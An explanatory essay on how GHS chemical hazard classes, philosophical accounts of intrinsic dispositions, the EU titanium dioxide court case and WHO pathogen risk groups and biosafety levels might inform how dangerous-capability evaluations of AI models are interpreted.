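# Hazard classification by intrinsic properties in chemical and biological safety as a model for dangerous AI capabilities

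## Hazard, risk and how chemicals are classified

Hazard classification sorts chemicals by the harm they can cause. Manufacturers use it to choose the warnings on a container, and governments base their rules for transport, workplaces and shops on it. A chemical's class depends on the substance itself, so poison in an intact, sealed drum in a locked store is still hazardous, even if nothing ever goes wrong. A car's brake, by contrast, protects people while it works and becomes dangerous when it fails. Standards for functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems in cars and machinery, start with malfunctions like the brake's and cover the harm that could follow.

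The difference between hazard and risk matters for artificial intelligence because developers and governments now test AI models for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, and they must decide what these tests establish. Toxicologists and regulators have worked on a similar question for decades and have documented their answer in detail.

Their common text is the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)*, cited here in its eighth revised edition (2019). A United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro called for such a system in 1992, and the first edition came out in 2003. Before then, one country might classify a chemical as flammable, or as a cause of cancer, while its neighbour did not. Exporters needed large staffs of experts to keep up with the differences, and many countries had no system at all. The drafters worked mainly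 from the existing rules of the United States, Canada and the European Union, and from the United Nations' own recommendations on transporting dangerous goods. They agreed early on that classification should be based mainly on a chemical's intrinsic properties, meaning those that come from the chemical itself.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the potential of a thing to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. For a chemical, this means a capacity to interfere with normal biological processes, or to burn, explode or corrode. Exposure is contact with the hazard: how much of the substance reaches a person or the environment, by what route and for how long. Risk is how likely and how severe harm is, once exposure or use comes into account. The United Nations puts the relation in what it calls a simple formula:

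hazard × exposure = risk

Nobody needs to put numbers into the formula, and no unit of hazard covers both a poison and an explosive. In practice, it means that people can lower a risk by reducing either the hazard or the exposure. The drum in the locked store combines a large hazard with almost no exposure, so the risk is small. A worker who opens it without gloves raises the exposure and therefore the risk, but the hazard stays the same.

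The United Nations text describes risk as the likelihood of harm. *What is classification?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds how serious the harm could be. It also notes that most hazardous chemicals in daily life can be used safely: "being able to cause harm doesn't mean something will cause harm". According to the page, suppliers must classify a chemical regardless of the amount they supply, so a jar and a tanker-load of the same liquid get the same class, although a spill from the tanker would be worse.

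Medicines show why hazard and risk need separate treatment. A patient's exposure is intentional, and a physician sets the dose. A drug regulator has already judged the risk at that dose acceptable, so the medicine's leaflet describes the risks of taking it as prescribed, not the intrinsic hazards of its ingredients. Workers who make the drug or clean up a spill are exposed differently, and no physician has set their dose. The United Nations expects the GHS to cover the drug at these earlier stages, though the system does not normally apply when a patient takes it.

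### From data to a hazard class

Classification under the GHS has only three steps. The classifier finds the relevant data on a substance, reviews them to identify its hazards, and compares them with agreed criteria to decide whether the substance counts as hazardous and to what degree. At no step does the classifier consider who will use the substance, in what building or with what protective equipment. The drafters wanted suppliers to be able to classify substances themselves as far as possible, so a company will often classify its own product.

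The GHS does not require new testing, and results that companies obtained under older national systems still count, which spares test animals. Some other laws, such as those on pesticides, do require new studies. For health and environmental hazards, the classifier may use any scientifically sound and validated method, but for physical hazards such as flammability, the criteria refer to particular tests.

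Because classification relies on existing data, a chemical that nobody has studied cannot be classified. The decision chart for skin corrosion ends in "classification not possible" when data are lacking and in "not classified" when the data fall short of the criteria. Someone who sees only a container without a warning cannot tell which applies.

Reviewing the data takes judgement. Good human evidence, such as records of occupational poisoning or a well-conducted epidemiological study, generally carries more weight than other evidence. But a lack of human cases does not necessarily override a sound animal study, because even a well-designed human study may include too few people to detect a rare and serious effect. A single positive study can justify classification if it is good enough. However, when researchers have clearly shown that the mechanism behind an effect in animals is not relevant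 to humans, the United Nations advises against classifying the substance for that effect.

Comparing a chemical with the criteria gives a hazard class and usually a category. The class is the kind of hazard, such as flammable solid, carcinogen or oral acute toxicity. The category is the degree of hazard within the class, with Category 1 the most severe. Flammable liquids have four categories and oral acute toxicity has five. The eighth edition has seventeen chapters on physical hazards, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards.

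Categories rank hazards only within their own class, so sharing a category number does not mean that a Category 1 flammable liquid and a Category 1 carcinogen are equally dangerous. No overall score combines a chemical's hazards. A substance that is flammable, toxic and corrosive has a separate classification for each hazard.

### Acute toxicity and the LD50

The procedure is most numerical for acute toxicity. This class covers serious harm, essentially death, after a single or short-term exposure by mouth, through the skin or by breathing. The usual measure for the first two routes is the LD50 ("lethal dose" for 50 per cent), the amount of a chemical that kills half of a group of test animals when given all at once. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. Toxicologists express the LD50 in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and they prefer to use rats for the oral route. If a chemical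 has an LD50 of 40 mg/kg, a 250-gram rat would receive 10 milligrams at that dose.

The LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals, is convenient because it varies less between experiments than the dose that kills the first animal or the last. But it does not measure how badly the survivors were hurt. It also misses cancers that might appear years later, which is why carcinogens have a separate class.

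The GHS limits formally apply to an "acute toxicity estimate", which is based on the LD50 if there is one and on other evidence if not. The limits for substances that people might swallow are as follows.

| Category | Oral limits (mg per kg of body weight) | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
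| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Suppose the drum in the locked store holds the powder with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg. The classifier finds one valid rat study and no human evidence that conflicts with it. Because the LD50 is between 5 and 50 mg/kg, the powder belongs in Category 2 for oral toxicity, whether or not the store is locked. The drum gets a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the statement "Fatal if swallowed". If the LD50 were 60 mg/kg, the powder would be in Category 3 and the statement would be "Toxic if swallowed".

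A substance's acute toxicity category depends on the route of exposure. Each route has its own limits, and in the most severe categories the limits for skin contact are higher than those for swallowing. Category 1 for skin contact extends to an LD50 of 50 mg/kg, so a substance with a dermal LD50 of 40 mg/kg falls within it. The same powder can therefore have two acute toxicity categories, and the supplier has to list both on its safety data sheet.

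Chemicals with LD50s of 49 and 51 mg/kg are about equally toxic to rats, but they fall into different categories because officials agreed on a cutoff of 50 while reconciling older systems. The United Nations says it settled on five categories to accommodate existing systems, and that the limits of Category 1 were already used, mainly in transport, to assign dangerous goods to packing groups. Category 5 is instead meant for substances of fairly low toxicity that may still endanger vulnerable people. The text discourages animal tests at the high doses in Category 5 unless the results would be directly relevant to protecting human health.

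### Labels and safety data sheets

Each combination of hazard class and category has a fixed set of label elements. The nine standard symbols include a flame, an exploding bomb and the skull and crossbones, and outside transport they normally appear in a red-framed square standing on one corner. The signal word is "Danger" for the more severe categories and "Warning" for most of the others. The hazard statement describes the harm. Suppliers may not change these elements, because harmonisation is meant to make the same hazard look the same in every country that adopts the GHS. They have more freedom with precautionary statements, which give advice on gloves, ventilation or storage, because the GHS has not fully standardised them. The label also identifies the product and its supplier.

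If a product has several hazards, "Danger" replaces the weaker "Warning" on its label, and a skull and crossbones replaces the exclamation mark, but nearly all the hazard statements stay. The label is still coarse. Oral Categories 1 and 2 have identical symbols and wording, although their upper limits differ by a factor of ten, so a reader who needs to know which category applies has to look at the safety data sheet.

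The safety data sheet has sixteen headings in a set order. The first ones cover the product's identity and hazards, and later ones cover first aid, fire-fighting, storage and toxicological data, including the numerical estimates used to assign the hazard category. Under the heading on exposure controls, the supplier lists limits set by national authorities. The supplier usually cannot know the workplace where the product will be used, so employers have to assess exposure there themselves when they plan training and protection.

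New evidence can change a chemical's hazard class even though the chemical itself has not changed. For example, a later study may show a long-term effect that nobody had noticed, which means the old label was incomplete. The United Nations expects suppliers to revise labels and safety data sheets promptly when they receive new and significant information, and to look for such information periodically even if none has reached them. Authorities that set an interval for this review typically choose three to five years.

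Officials disagree about how well hazard labels suit consumers. Shoppers have no training and often see only the label, so some authorities prefer warnings that reflect the likelihood of injury in ordinary use. Others think buyers have a right to know the hazards themselves. The GHS lets authorities allow risk-based consumer labels, as long as the underlying classification still uses the hazard criteria. These labels may leave out some long-term effects, including cancer, when the expected exposure makes them unlikely. That may spare people irrelevant warnings, but it makes the label depend on a forecast of how they will use the product. I would not trust that forecast equally for a floor cleaner and a solvent used in a closed garage.

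### What the system leaves to others

The United Nations leaves risk assessment and limits on the concentration of a vapour that workers may breathe during a shift to each country's competent authorities, rather than harmonising them through the GHS. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe harm is under given conditions of use, and both tasks need information about exposure. Bans are also decisions about managing risk, although legislators sometimes let a hazard class trigger one. HSE similarly describes classification as identifying intrinsic hazards and supplying information for later decisions about risk control.

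Governments can also adopt the system in part, treating its classes and categories as building blocks. An authority may leave out a whole class, or the milder categories within one, but it should not change the numerical limits, and it may not skip a more severe category while keeping a milder one. The transport rules, for instance, cover oral toxicity only up to an LD50 of 300 mg/kg. A substance with an oral LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg can therefore be transported without a toxicity label but need one at a factory. Its toxicity and the Category 4 range it falls into are the same in both places, but the two sets of rules serve different audiences.

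None of this binds a country until it becomes national law. A draft resolution in the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) "invites" governments that have not yet implemented the GHS to do so through national procedures or legislation. Many already have. The European Union has its own regulation on classification, labelling and packaging. The American workplace rule, *Hazard communication* (in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations), aims to be consistent with the United Nations text. Its purpose is to inform employers and their staff about the hazards of all chemicals that companies produce or import.

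A committee of experts revises the GHS every two years. The eleventh revised edition, from 2025, is current; the twelfth was still at the stage of draft amendments in July 2026, according to CIRS Group, a consultancy on chemical regulation. The eleventh still includes the chapters *Purpose, scope and application of the globally harmonized system of classification* (2025) and *Acute toxicity* (2025), both from UNECE, the United Nations commission that publishes the text. Summaries of recent changes suggest that the basic scheme of 2019 is still in place. *UN Publishes GHS Rev 10* (2023), a notice from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, lists the tenth edition's new material on desensitised explosives, test methods without animals and precautionary statements. For the eleventh, the United Nations lists changes on aerosols, skin sensitisation and simple asphyxiants, along with a new class for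 substances that contribute to global warming. Neither list includes changes to the oral toxicity limits or the three steps, but both are selective, so a company labelling a product should take its figures from the edition that its national law has adopted.

### The same question about AI models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training the model on data. The models discussed here can write text and computer code and work through technical problems. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. A scaffold is the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that the combined system can, for example, run the code it has written and correct the errors. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's dangerous capability from being used, such as training the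 model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or restricting who has access. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. In cybersecurity, for example, testers might set the model to break into a practice network and record how far it gets.

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is much like a toxicologist's work. Testers look for a capacity to do harm, often before the public has access to the model, and the developer may have decided in advance what level of capability will require extra precautions. A model that gives expert help with an attack may be working exactly as its developers built it to work. But people also worry that a refusal can fail, a filter can miss something, or a system can behave in ways its developers never intended, and an engineer would recognise those as failures. This leaves open whether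 a capable model is more like a poison, which is dangerous because of its intrinsic properties, or a brake, which is dangerous when it fails.

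## What makes a hazard intrinsic

Toxicity is a capacity to harm living things, and how much harm a chemical does depends on the organism. Dogs can die from an amount of chocolate that their owners eat without trouble, because dogs clear theobromine, a stimulant in cocoa, much more slowly than people do. An LD50 from a rat study likewise depends on both the chemical and the rats. It may seem odd, then, that the GHS counts toxicity among a chemical's intrinsic properties. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether properties like this are intrinsic, and European judges had to take up the same question when manufacturers challenged a cancer classification in court.

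### Dispositions and exact copies

A disposition is a property that shows itself only in certain circumstances. A fragile glass breaks if someone drops it, and a soluble tablet dissolves if someone puts it in water. The glass is fragile even while it stands on a shelf, and plenty of fragile things never break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "power", "tendency", "capacity", "ability" and "capability" among the other words for such properties. Toxicity is also a disposition, since a toxic powder is toxic even while it is sealed in a drum in a locked store.

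The obvious conditional definition of a disposition fails in some cases, which David Lewis (1997) discussed in *Finkish Dispositions*. It says that a thing is disposed to give a certain response if it would give that response on meeting a certain stimulus. Suppose a machine turns a tough glass brittle the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would break if struck, but it is not fragile while it sits on the shelf. The definition can also miss a disposition that a thing does have. In an example from *Unfinkable Dispositions*, a person who swallows a poison would survive because she has an antidote ready. The substance is still a poison, and the antidote interferes with its effects without changing its chemistry.

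Philosophers test whether a property is intrinsic by imagining atom-for-atom copies of an object in different surroundings, under the same laws of nature. The property is intrinsic if every copy must share it, and extrinsic if copies could differ. Two duplicate coins have the same shape wherever they are, but one may be the coin nearest the door while the other is not.

Toxicity passes this test. A duplicate of the powder on a lifeless planet would have nothing to poison, but it would still kill a rat that swallowed enough of it. Lewis pointed out that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and together produce the response. The powder is disposed to poison the rat, and the rat is disposed to fall ill from the powder. Toxicity is about effects on organisms, but a chemical can be toxic without any organisms around it.

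### A key that stops opening a door

Many philosophers have held that all dispositions are intrinsic in this sense. The philosopher Seungbae Park, who agrees, counts Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar among them. Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some are not, and her best-known example is a key.

A key opens a particular front door until the owner changes the lock. The key has the same metal and notches as before, but it can no longer open the door. A perfect duplicate still works in a house where the owner kept the old lock. The two keys therefore differ in their power to open the front door, although they are exactly alike in themselves. McKitrick argued that this power has the usual marks of a disposition. It has a typical trigger (someone inserts the key and turns it) and a typical result (the door opens), and while the old lock is in place,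 it is true that the trigger would produce the result. Her other examples include weight, which depends on gravity as well as on the object, and vulnerability. A town becomes less vulnerable when its neighbours build a sea wall, even if nothing in the town changes.

One reply is that the key has lost nothing, because it can still open any lock with the right arrangement of pins, and the front door no longer has such a lock. McKitrick can agree that the key keeps this general power, but she claims that the narrower power to open this door is also a disposition, and that the key has lost it. Which power matters depends on whether someone is sorting keys or trying to get into the house.

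Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects her definition in favour of his own. He considers his simpler, and he thinks hers conflicts with the accounts of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" that she and Lewis accept. He also appeals to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. That intuition is strong for a fragile glass or a poison but much weaker for the key, because it is hard to say what opening the front door would mean if there were no door.

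Poisons can behave like the key when the description names a particular target. Some populations of rats have evolved resistance to warfarin, a common rat poison. Warfarin's molecular structure has not changed, and it still kills rats without the resistance, but it has lost much of its power to kill the rats in certain barns. Its classification as toxic to rats in general can remain correct even though a claim about its power to kill the rats in one of those barns no longer holds.

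### The footnote in the GHS

The GHS states that hazard classification considers only intrinsic hazardous properties, but a footnote adds that classifiers must sometimes also consider hazards that arise from other properties. Its examples are the physical state of a substance, such as its pressure and temperature, and the properties of substances produced by certain chemical reactions, such as the flammability of gas given off on contact with water.

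People breathe nitrogen all day, but a steel cylinder of compressed nitrogen can burst with great force. The molecules are the same in both cases, so a chemist would say that the pressure is not a property of nitrogen. It is still a property of the gas in that cylinder, because an exact copy of that gas would have its molecules just as tightly packed. Whether a hazard is intrinsic therefore depends partly on what we classify, which here could be the chemical nitrogen or nitrogen in this physical state. The footnote lets the GHS cover both without choosing between them.

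### Titanium dioxide in court

This ambiguity led to a legal dispute over titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, plastics, papers, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed that the European Union classify it as a presumed human carcinogen (Category 1B) when inhaled. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment agreed that it should be classified, but only as a suspected carcinogen (the weaker Category 2). The European Commission adopted the committee's classification in a regulation dated October 2019.

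The classification covered titanium dioxide only in powder form containing at least 1 per cent of particles with an aerodynamic diameter of 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or less, as the General Court of the European Union recorded in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). Particles of that size are small enough to breathe in. The Commission explained in an attached note that the hazard arises only when people inhale so much dust that their lungs can no longer clear the particles properly, a condition toxicologists call lung overload. This leads to chronic inflammation, from which tumours can develop. The Commission also stated in the note that this description was not itself a criterion for classification.

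Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the classification in November 2022 on two grounds. *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises both.

One ground concerned a study by Heinrich and colleagues, on which the committee had relied heavily, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the dust. If the rats' lungs were too full, the tumours might be little more than an effect of gross overload, so the committee calculated how much space the dust took up. It divided the mass of the dust by the density of single particles. But very fine particles clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense than a single particle. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would fill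 twice the space. The General Court held that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors and that its finding of an acceptable overload was implausible.

The other ground concerned the word "intrinsic", which EU law does not define. A substance counts as a carcinogen under that law only if it has the intrinsic property to cause cancer. The General Court read the word literally, as referring to "properties which a substance has in and of itself". The committee had conceded that the toxicity here was not intrinsic "in a classical sense". The hazard came only from breathable particles in a certain form, size and quantity, and only when they overloaded the lung. The judges also observed that other poorly soluble dusts of low toxicity have the same effect. They concluded that the Commission had made a manifest error in treating this hazard as an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide.

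France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher of the two courts. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave the judges a non-binding opinion. *Titanium Dioxide*, Andromachi Kila's 2025 analysis for the law firm Fieldfisher, describes Ćapeta's reasoning. Ćapeta thought the General Court had substituted its own scientific judgement for the committee's and had read "intrinsic" too narrowly. She argued that the term should include hazards from a specific form, physical state, characteristic or use of a substance, partly because the law's purpose is to protect health and partly because the GHS supports a broad reading. She recommended that the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment.

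The Court of Justice did not follow her recommendation. On 1 August 2025 it dismissed the appeals, and the classification remained annulled. But the higher court upheld less of the earlier judgment than the result suggests, as its own press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), makes clear:

- The Court of Justice agreed that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the rat study. This was enough to justify the annulment.
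- It found that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that question needed a scientific assessment.
- It did not examine the ground about intrinsic properties. The General Court had included that ground only for the sake of completeness, so the annulment would stand whether or not the reasoning was right.

The Court of Justice has therefore neither approved nor rejected the narrow reading of "intrinsic". Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm on the winning side, maintains that the General Court's interpretation remains in full effect. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, says it would have been helpful for the Court of Justice to examine the term. RIVM would still classify the powder as a suspected carcinogen, as a precaution, although it acknowledges that scientists disagree about whether the effect in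 rats also occurs in people. Lawyers can cite the General Court's reading as a precedent, but it is not yet known whether it would survive an appeal.

The reading is also open to doubt on its merits. An exact copy of the powder would have the same particle size and overload a lung just as readily, so the hazard passes the duplicate test. How much someone inhales is a matter of exposure. Every poison needs a sufficient dose, and if that made a hazard extrinsic, no substance with an LD50 would be intrinsically toxic. The stronger point in the General Court's favour is that other fine dusts have the same effect. That does not make the hazard extrinsic, since many different acids burn skin and each is corrosive. But it does suggest that the regulators may have put the wrong name on the label, and that the hazard belongs to poorly soluble fine dust of any kind.

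### What it means for a model to have a capability

Calling an AI model "capable" of something also seems to attribute a disposition to it. The model may never do the thing, just as the glass may never break. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) develop this idea into what they call a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model is capable of something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried" to do it. They put "tried" in quotation marks because it is doubtful that a model intends anything, and they spend much of the paper defining the word in a way that suits software.

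Both parts of the condition, that the model tries and that it succeeds reliably, matter when interpreting a test result. If a tester asks a model to find a flaw in a program and it refuses or replies with a poem, it has not tried, so the tester learns little about whether it could find the flaw. Requiring reliable success rules out luck, since a model that guesses a four-digit code once in ten thousand attempts cannot crack the code in any useful sense.

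Technical researchers have independently reached similar definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget, from those it has practically no chance of solving to those it solves with at least a set minimum probability. Only the latter count as reliable capabilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure does not show that the model lacks the capability, because it may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the answer.

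*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts its definition in mathematical form. A model M has a capability when

average of m(M; q, p) ≥ τ

Here m is a score for the model's behaviour, q is a question, and p is a prompt, the text that sets the model its task. The average runs over a range of questions and prompts and must clearly exceed a baseline, τ. The result must also hold when someone slightly rewords the question or prompt. The same model may count as having the capability under one range of prompts but not under another.

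*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures "intrinsic capability" on tasks in which one step depends on earlier ones, as when a model must read figures off a chart before adding them up. The researchers measure how often the model succeeds unaided, with correct results supplied for the earlier steps, and with wrong ones. Intrinsic capability is the success rate with correct results. "Intrinsic" here means that the researchers have separated one skill from the skills it depends on by fixing the test conditions. The model's performance still depends on those conditions.

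A capability is still intrinsic when it depends on conditions like these. Solubility also depends on conditions, so a chemist who reports it has to name the liquid and the temperature. Solubility is still a property of the tablet itself, because an exact copy would dissolve just as well under the same conditions.

### Identical weights and a repaired server

The duplicate test can actually be carried out on a model, because its weights (its parameters) are a file of numbers that anyone who has the file can copy perfectly. Suppose two companies hold the same weights. One has given the model a scaffold, while the other only lets it answer questions. The first company's system finds software flaws that the second company's never finds. The weights still have the same capabilities, because the second copy would do equally well with the same scaffold. Since the systems differ, each company has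 to say whether it is describing the weights or the whole system, much as the classifier had to choose between nitrogen and nitrogen under pressure.

Suppose a model can break into a hospital's server by using a flaw in the server's software. The hospital installs a patch that removes the flaw, and the model's attempts begin to fail. On the conditional account, the model has lost a capability, because it would no longer succeed if it tried. Yet its weights have not changed, and a copy of the model could still break into an identical server without the patch. The model lost the power to break into this server because the server changed, so that power is extrinsic in McKitrick's sense.

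Philosophers distinguish a general ability from a specific one. A tennis champion who has left her racket at home still has the general ability to play tennis, but she cannot play right now. Similarly, the model can still find and use flaws of that type, but it cannot at present use one against the hospital. An evaluator who tests the model on a practice network with known flaws measures its general ability, while the hospital's security staff mainly want to know about the specific one.

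### The argument that capabilities are intrinsic

With these distinctions in place, someone who wants to treat dangerous capabilities as chemists treat toxicity can argue as follows.

1. A capability is a disposition: a model has it if the model would reliably succeed at a task if it tried.
2. Exact copies of a model succeed at the same rate when they try the same task under the same conditions.
3. If exact copies cannot differ in a disposition, the disposition is intrinsic.
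4. The capabilities that evaluators consider dangerous are general ones, defined by a type of task and stated conditions, so exact copies cannot differ in them.

Therefore dangerous capabilities are intrinsic properties of models.

Defining a capability by what happens if a model tries requires deciding what counts as trying. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which testers can bring out by prompting or steering the model, from absent ones, which need further training. If further training counts as trying, the model that succeeds has different weights from the one people wanted to assess. The definition also faces the antidote problem, because something outside the model may block every attempt while leaving the model's skill intact. Defenders can add "under suitable conditions", as defenders of a similar definition of toxicity do, but they must then say which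 conditions are suitable.

The claim about exact copies is close to certain if the conditions are the same, but it is less certain what is being copied. Weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and the output depends on the software that runs them and on how much computing the model may use on each attempt. One can treat all of this as part of the conditions, but then "this model can do X" is an incomplete statement, like "this powder is soluble" without naming the liquid. This is a reason to report the conditions carefully, but it does not show that the capability is extrinsic.

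A disposition that passes the duplicate test may still not be intrinsic in every sense that matters. Park uses a different definition, and the General Court required more than the test does. On its reading, a hazard that any exact copy of a powder would share was still not a property of the substance "in and of itself". A lawyer could similarly attribute an AI model's capability to its scaffold if the model succeeds only because of that scaffold, and the scaffold would make many other models succeed too. The philosophical definition would not settle that case, so a law that used the word "intrinsic" for AI models would need to define it.

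The claim that dangerous capabilities are general is the weakest step. General skill at finding flaws is dangerous because real hospitals run software with such flaws, and the danger would shrink if they all repaired it. The danger also depends on how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which varies by user. So a capability can be intrinsic to a model even though its danger depends on circumstances outside the model. Toxicology has a milder form of the same problem. Human bodies change so slowly that a sound toxicity study from fifty years ago can still support a classification. Warfarin resistance is a notable exception because the target changed within a few decades. Software can change in an afternoon. A model that succeeds against a live server today may fail after the next patch, even with the same weights, but it would get the same result both times against a preserved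 copy of the old server.

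## Pathogen risk groups and laboratory containment

Much of the harm pathogens do also depends on their surroundings. Measles spreads quickly through a town where nobody is vaccinated but hardly at all through one where nearly everybody is. Laboratory safety rules therefore grade the pathogen by risk group and the precautions for a particular piece of work by containment level. Both scales run from 1 to 4, and many laboratories came to set the containment level by simply matching it to the risk group. The World Health Organization (WHO) has discouraged this practice since at least 2004.

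### Four groups of pathogens

The classic version of both scales comes from WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, third edition* (2004). It sorts microorganisms into these four risk groups:

| Risk group | Disease | Spread | Prevention and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely in people or animals | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Possible, but unlikely to be a serious hazard to laboratory workers or the community | Limited | Available |
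| 3 | Usually serious | Not ordinarily from one infected individual to another | Available |
| 4 | Usually serious | Passes readily between individuals | Usually not available |

WHO summarises each risk group by its risk to the individual and its risk to the community. Group 3 pathogens pose a high risk to the individual and a low risk to the community, while Group 4 pathogens pose a high risk to both. A pathogen that causes serious disease and spreads readily but responds well to treatment fits neither group's definition, so whoever classifies it has to decide which of these features matters most.

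WHO left that decision to each country or region. It asked them to draw up their own lists, using four criteria:

- how readily the organism causes disease
- how it spreads and which species it infects, which may depend on immunity in the local population, how densely the hosts live and how they move about, whether insects or other carriers are present, and standards of hygiene
- whether effective prevention, such as a vaccine or clean water, is available locally
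- whether effective treatment is available locally, allowing for the possibility of drug resistance

Only the first criterion is close to the intrinsic properties that the GHS uses to classify chemicals. The last two fail the duplicate test, because two identical samples of a virus can belong in different risk groups if one is in a country with a vaccine and the other is in a country without one. The GHS, by contrast, classifies a poison the same way even if an antidote is readily available. The word "risk" in "risk group" is therefore accurate, since the grade depends on both the pathogen and the defences around it.

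National lists differ accordingly. For example, some countries put the bacterium that causes anthrax in Group 2 and others put it in Group 3, according to Bickell in the biosafety blog *Behind the Biohazard Sign*. This may be partly because the bacterium's strains differ and partly because of local conditions. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* similarly says that precautions might reasonably differ between a country where infected carcasses are common and one where anthrax is rare.

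### Four levels of containment

The containment level, which WHO and the American agencies call the biosafety level (BSL), describes a laboratory and how people work in it. At Level 1, staff work on an open bench using good basic technique. Level 2 adds protective clothing, a biohazard sign and a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that filters its exhaust air. Staff use the cabinet for work that might produce aerosols, which are airborne droplets or particles small enough to breathe in. At Level 3, access is controlled, air flows inwards, and staff use a cabinet or similar device for all work with the pathogen. Level 4 laboratories have an airlock at the entrance and a shower at the exit, and staff either handle the pathogen inside a sealed cabinet or wear suits kept at positive pressure. The AI company Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scale.

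In the third edition, WHO already required laboratories to choose a level through a risk assessment in which the risk group was only one consideration. Work with a Group 2 agent would generally need Level 2. But if an experiment produced aerosols at high concentration, Level 3 might be more appropriate because it contains them better, even though the agent would still be in Group 2.

A laboratory may also have to choose a level before it knows what it is handling. A hospital laboratory cannot control what arrives in its samples, so WHO wanted every diagnostic laboratory designed for Level 2 or above. It set the same minimum for handling samples when too little is known to assess their risk properly. This is more cautious than the GHS, under which an unstudied chemical may go unclassified.

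### How the two scales merged

The third edition of WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual included a table that matched Risk Group 1 with Biosafety Level 1, Risk Group 2 with Biosafety Level 2, and so on. WHO explained in the accompanying text that the table related the two scales but did not "equate" them, though many readers seem to have overlooked this distinction.

According to *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety* (Kojima, Booth and colleagues, 2018), a proposal in *Science*, people came to assume that all work with a Group 3 pathogen had to take place at Level 3, and likewise for the other numbers, so laboratories did not routinely assess their own procedures. People also applied risk groups internationally, although WHO had intended each country to set them for its own conditions. The confusion between groups and levels appears even in careful documents. In its rules for COVID-19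 research, the University of Cape Town called the virus "a biosafety level (BSL) 3 pathogen", although biosafety levels apply to work, not to viruses. The next sentence of the rules applied Level 3 specifically to growing the virus.

Choosing containment by pathogen alone can be an expensive mistake. Kojima and colleagues pointed out that laboratories had typically handled viruses such as Ebola only in high containment, whatever the procedure, and argued that this might have led countries to build more of these facilities than they needed. Their complex ventilation and waste systems are expensive to build and run, and few laboratories in poorer countries can afford them without outside support. Money spent on one such facility is not available for routine work in other laboratories, which may become less safe as a result.

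Technology had also changed since WHO published its first manual in 1983, the year in which, according to the proposal, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) was invented. PCR copies genetic material until there is enough to detect, so a laboratory can identify a pathogen without growing it. Before PCR, many diagnoses required a live culture, and the agent alone was a better guide to the danger of the work.

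In the proposal, Kojima and colleagues also cited a review of recent laboratory infections, most of which resulted from human factors such as misused protective equipment, poor training and missing procedures rather than malfunctioning engineering controls. This is good evidence for spending more on training, but weaker evidence that laboratories could manage with fewer engineering controls, because working ventilation and cabinets may be why so few infections came from equipment. Kojima and colleagues limited their claim to routine diagnosis and to research without high concentrations or large volumes, where they saw no evidence that complex facilities make staff safer.

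### The fourth edition

WHO adopted the *Science* proposal as policy almost unchanged. Kojima coordinated WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), and his six co-authors on the proposal were the manual's scientific contributors. The two texts therefore present one group's view, although many outside reviewers and organisations commented on the manual.

In its foreword, WHO says the old scales may be a "logical starting point" but that they led to the "misconception" that a pathogen's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. WHO explains that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. For example, it says a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO uses "hazard" and "risk" in nearly the same way as the chemical regulators do.

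A laboratory following the fourth edition of WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual estimates the likelihood of an exposure or release separately from the severity of its consequences. Handling needles or producing aerosols makes an exposure more likely. A low infectious dose, meaning that a small amount of the agent can infect someone, makes the consequences of an exposure worse without making it more likely. A high concentration or volume of the agent increases both likelihood and severity. WHO expects staff competence to affect likelihood more than any other factor.

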